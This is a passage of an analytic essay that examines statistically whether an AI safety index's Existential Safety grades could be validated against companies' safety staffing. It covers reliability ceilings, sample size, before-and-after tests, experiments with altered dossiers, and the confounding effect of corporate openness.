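Even a perfect relationship between grades and staffing would look imperfect, because both measures contain errors. Reliability runs from 0 to 1. If a grade has a reliability of 0.7, then 70 percent of the variation between companies' grades reflects real differences and the rest is noise. Random errors shrink, or attenuate, the correlation that an analyst should expect to see:

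expected observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the grade × reliability of the criterion)

Suppose the grade has a reliability of 0.7 and the headcount 0.6. The square root of 0.7 × 0.6 is about 0.65, so a perfect relationship would show up, on average, as a correlation of 0.65. A true correlation of 0.5 would show up as 0.32.

These two reliabilities are assumptions, since FLI publishes nothing from which to calculate one. Journal peer review gives a rough idea of what to expect from experts. *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review* (2014) cites a meta-analysis of 48 studies of journal reviewers, in which the average reliability of a single review was 0.34. If one reviewer has reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts that the average of k reviewers has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Starting from 0.34, that gives 0.61 for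 three reviewers, 0.72 for five and 0.78 for seven. If safety experts agree about as well as journal reviewers do, FLI would need five of them on Existential Safety to reach 0.7, and in July 2025 it probably had three.

Safety experts may grade more reliably than this, because Anthropic and Mistral differ more than two papers submitted to the same journal usually do. But the higher reliability would come mostly from the gap between the leaders and the rest. Reliability among the top three companies, which most readers want to compare, could be much lower.

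In grant review, too, low agreement among reviewers limits how well any outside measure can agree with them, according to *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026). Reviewers disagree largely because the judgment is many-sided. *Reliability and Comparability of Peer Review Results* (2013) found that ratings correlated with citation measures more often in evaluations where the reviewers agreed more. Other factors mattered more, though, so a more reliable panel would help the test without guaranteeing a good result.

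Yes-or-no questions don't guarantee that scorers will agree. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, two scorers agreed on 89.4 percent of 1,300 items. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on 30 items, and their two scorers agreed on only 75.6 percent. They call this substantial, but the companies passed about 53 percent of the items, so two scorers guessing at that pass rate would have agreed about half the time. Correcting for chance gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.51, which is moderate by the usual rule of thumb. Wang, Huang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vague wording in the commitments, and "how much does this company invest in safety?" is vague too unless the form defines it.

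The reliability of the headcount is easier to establish. Two analysts can independently count staff at the same companies, using the same written rules, and compare results. Audited figures under one definition might reach a reliability of 0.9, which would raise the ceiling from 0.65 to 0.79.

An analyst can also estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the ceiling. For the July 2026 grades and FLI's paper counts, which correlate at 0.84, this gives 1.30, above the maximum possible correlation of 1. Paper counts may be more reliable than 0.6, and chance can push the correlation in a small sample above the ceiling. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated, which can't be true when reviewers see the counts.

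### What nine companies can show

Nine companies are too few for this test. Their rank correlation would have to reach about 0.70 to meet the usual standard, which is that a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, would arise less than 5 percent of the time if the two rankings were unrelated. If two companies withhold their headcounts, the correlation among the remaining seven would have to reach about 0.79.

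The table uses assumed reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6. The third column gives the number of companies needed for an 80 percent chance of a significant result, the usual target.

| True correlation | Expected observed correlation | Companies needed | Chance of a significant result with nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.65 | About 16 | 47% |
| 0.8 | 0.52 | About 27 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | About 72 | 13% |

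If FLI's grades followed staffing perfectly apart from random error, a test with nine companies would still fail to detect the relationship slightly more than half the time. Better measurement would greatly reduce the number of companies needed, but even with no measurement error, detecting a true correlation of 0.5 would take about 29. These figures come from a standard approximation for ordinary correlations, and rank correlations need slightly larger samples.

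Tied grades are another problem. In July 2026 two companies got a D+ in Existential Safety, one got a D, and six got an F. Even if the companies' safety headcounts matched these grades as closely as possible, the rank correlation could not exceed 0.84, because the headcounts would differ among the six F companies and the grades would not. There are 252 ways to distribute these nine grades among nine companies, and only six of them would produce a significant positive correlation with a given ranking by headcount. In all six, the three companies graded above F include the two with the most safety staff, and the other ranks fifth or higher by headcount.

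A significant result would therefore mainly show that the big three have more safety staff than most of the others, which few people doubt. Unrounded scores would remove many of the ties. The Future of Life Institute must have unrounded scores, because its scorecard gives overall scores to two decimal places.

The correlation of 0.84 is also imprecise because it comes from only nine companies. Its approximate 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.40 to 0.97, so the relationship could be anywhere from modest to nearly perfect. The approximation ignores ties and treats ranks as ordinary measurements. One common adjustment for ranks lowers the bottom of the interval to about 0.28. Neither interval accounts for the contamination of the paper counts, and a larger sample wouldn't fix that problem.

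FLI could grade more companies. Wang and colleagues covered 16, but these included Adobe, Palantir and Apple, which probably have few or no researchers working on extreme risks. Adding twenty such companies would raise the correlation, since they would get an F and have almost no safety staff, but it would tell us hardly anything new. The plan should therefore also require a result for companies above some minimum, say five safety FTEs, though there may not be 29 such companies in the world.

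### Repeated editions and before-and-after tests

FLI's four editions contain 30 company grades, just over the 29 that a test without measurement error would need. But they cover only nine companies, six of which appear in all four editions. Anthropic's July grade, for example, mostly repeats its December grade, because many of the same people gave it on much of the same evidence. If companies' grades and staff numbers both correlate at 0.9 between editions, the 30 grades carry about as much information as grades from ten independent companies.

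Changes in staffing and grades are more informative than their levels, because comparing changes removes lasting differences between companies. If OpenAI's safety staff grows by half and Google DeepMind's stays the same, a valid grade should rise for OpenAI relative to Google DeepMind. An analyst would pick a staffing change from a source that the reviewers hadn't seen, measure the company's grade before and after, and subtract the average grade change at companies where staffing stayed flat. The panel and the grading scale should stay the same, or at least change in the same way for every company.

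The six companies that FLI graded in both December 2024 and July 2025 give an idea of how large the change in the grade would have to be. Excluding OpenAI, their Existential Safety scores changed by between -0.57 and +0.16. Given that spread, OpenAI's score would have had to fall by about 1.04 points to stand out at the 5 percent level. Its score in December 2024 was only 0.93, so even if the panel had cut it to zero because of the departures, the fall could not have been distinguished statistically from ordinary variation.

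Ranking the changes doesn't help much either. If OpenAI's fall had been the largest of the six, chance alone would produce that result one time in six. A stronger test would need several staffing events at different companies, chosen in advance by a rule such as "technical safety staff changed by at least 30 percent in six months." If the panel's grades moved in the right direction in, say, nine events out of ten, that would be good evidence that they track staffing. At the current rate of two editions a year, collecting ten events with reliable headcounts would take years.

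### An experiment with altered dossiers

An experiment could avoid the shortage of companies by asking reviewers to grade fictional developers. The researcher would write grading sheets that differ only in the stated staffing and assign them to reviewers at random. Any difference in grades would then have to come from the stated staffing or from chance.

The staffing lines can also separate amount from share:

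| | 2 percent of technical staff | 8 percent of technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| 40 safety FTEs | 40 of 2,000 | 40 of 500 |
| 160 safety FTEs | 160 of 8,000 | 160 of 2,000 |

If reviewers respond to the amount, the bottom row should get better grades than the top row. If they respond to the share, the right column should get better grades than the left. The company with 8,000 technical staff might impress some reviewers by its size alone, so every sheet should give total staff.

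No reviewer should grade two sheets that differ only in one number, because that would make the study's purpose obvious. The researcher could write four different sheets, each combining a strategy, a monitoring plan, a list of papers and a grant program. One reviewer would see sheet A with a staffing line of 40 of 500, sheet B with 160 of 8,000 and so on, and the next would see the same sheets with the staffing lines rotated. Every reviewer would grade each sheet once and each staffing line once. The sheets should mix material from several companies, since an expert would recognize Anthropic from its interpretability papers even with the name removed.

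Seven reviewers would be too few unless the effect is large. Suppose random variation in a reviewer's grades has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, after adjusting for the reviewer's strictness and each sheet's quality. Detecting an effect of 0.3 points, one step such as D to D+, would then take about 24 reviewers. A panel of seven could reliably detect only effects of about 0.6 points or more. Recruiting 24 qualified people is feasible because they don't need to be as famous as FLI's panel. However, reviewers who know the field less well might rely more on an explicit number.

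The same method can test other influences on the grades. Listing the same 40 staff as either one team or eight subteams would show whether OpenAI's long survey answer could have impressed reviewers. Another test could keep the staff at 40 and change the paper count from 5 to 45.

This would be the most informative test that anyone could run soon, but it would show only whether reviewers respond to staffing when they know it, which is a narrower question than the other tests address. Real grading sheets contain hardly any headcounts, so a strong effect would mean only that the grades could track staffing if companies disclosed it. Finding no effect would be more damaging, because it would suggest that better disclosure alone wouldn't make the Existential Safety grade a measure of resourcing.

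### Separating resources from openness

A company that publishes a lot gives reviewers more evidence to credit, and it may also have more safety staff. Grades could therefore correlate with safety headcounts even if reviewers rewarded only openness. Among companies that disclose equally, a valid resourcing grade should be higher for those that allocate more to safety.

Suppose grades correlate at 0.7 with allocation and at 0.8 with disclosure, and allocation and disclosure correlate at 0.7 with each other. A partial correlation removes the part of the agreement between grades and allocation that disclosure can account for. Here it is (0.7 − 0.8 × 0.7) / √((1 − 0.8²) × (1 − 0.7²)) = 0.33, less than half the original 0.7. With nine companies, its 95 percent interval would run from about −0.49 to 0.84, so the sample is also too small for this test.

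Wang and colleagues' results show that a company's openness can differ from the resources it gives to safety. They counted only what companies themselves had published, and OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent. But OpenAI failed the item closest to resources, which asked whether a company empowers its trust and safety team by resourcing it adequately or giving it authority. Only Google and Inflection passed, because their teams could check products before launch and block malicious users, which is evidence of authority more than of staff numbers.

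The measure of disclosure shouldn't come from FLI's reviewers, whose impressions of each company would affect both it and the grades. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a better source, although it also has errors. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, complained that one edition marked the model BLOOM-Z as not reporting who owned the compute behind it, although the model's paper did report this. If the disclosure measure is noisy, adjusting for it removes only part of the influence of openness, and the remaining correlation between grades and staffing will be too high.

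The test also needs a rule for missing evidence. The AI Pluralism Index publishes one score based on the evidence it found, another based only on the items it could assess, and the proportion of items it could assess. FLI could do the same for resourcing.

Altering the dossiers that reviewers grade isolates the effect of a company's openness better than any statistical adjustment. A researcher can describe the same 40 safety staff in two paragraphs in one version and ten pages in another, then compare the grades. If the longer description earns a better grade, reviewers are rewarding disclosure itself.

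### Which results would count

Researchers should state in the test plan which results would count against the grades, because almost any result from a small sample can be explained away afterward.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| About 30 companies, a correlation near the ceiling, and a clear relationship among companies that disclose equally | Strong support for the grade as a measure of allocation |
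| A high correlation that disappears at equal disclosure | The grade mostly measures openness |
| A correlation of 0.1 with 29 companies | Strong evidence against a close relationship |
| A correlation of 0.1 with nine companies | Almost no evidence either way |
| Reviewers respond to staffing in the dossiers, but real grades don't follow headcounts | Reviewers value staffing but can't see it |
| Reviewers ignore staffing in a large dossier experiment | Any correlation in the real grades comes from something else |

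A correlation of 0.1 is stronger evidence against the grades with 29 companies than with nine because the confidence interval is narrower. With 29 companies the interval runs from -0.28 to 0.45, which excludes the 0.52 expected from a true correlation of 0.8. With nine it runs from -0.60 to 0.72, which includes the 0.65 expected from a perfect relationship. Finding no correlation among FLI's nine companies would therefore not show that the grades are invalid.

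Results can also conflict between measures. If the grades track the number of safety staff but not their share of all staff, a higher grade would be evidence that a company has a bigger safety effort, but not that it gives safety higher priority relative to its size.

### Should an index have to measure allocation?

FLI could fairly object that this is the wrong test, because its scale is for judging strategy, and staff and compute are only inputs. A company can waste them or use them for work that mostly improves its products. On this view, a grade that closely tracked headcount would be worse, because it would reward size over good planning.

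There is also a case for rewarding openness, because outsiders can check and build on published safety research. An index may also do good just by putting pressure on companies. Wang and colleagues cite a study of the Corporate Accountability Index, which scores technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights. The study drew on internal documents and interviews with companies and civil society groups, and found that the index gave social movements clear, newsworthy information they could use.

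These are good reasons for FLI not to redesign its index around headcounts, but they limit what anyone can cite the grades for. A journalist can cite them to report that the reviewers judged OpenAI slightly better prepared for extreme risks than Google DeepMind in July 2026, but not to claim that OpenAI invests more in safety.

The benchmark audits reach a similar position. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* treats a score as evidence for a claim only if a warrant, meaning an argument, connects the two. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* concludes that a benchmark's practical value depends partly on whether the way it was run suits the claim it is used to support. The index grades have no warrant connecting them to claims about how companies allocate resources.

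Most readers never see the grading scale. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) covered the December 2025 edition under a headline about "some of the worst grades possible on an existential safety index." A reader could easily conclude that the graded companies spend little on safety. FLI could prevent some of this misreading by stating beside the Existential Safety grades that they don't measure staff, compute or budgets.

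If the grade judges strategy, it still needs validation, but against a different criterion. One possible start is to remove the companies' names from their published plans and have a second panel rank the plans. If that panel put them in a very different order from the grades, the grade would be a doubtful measure of strategy as well.
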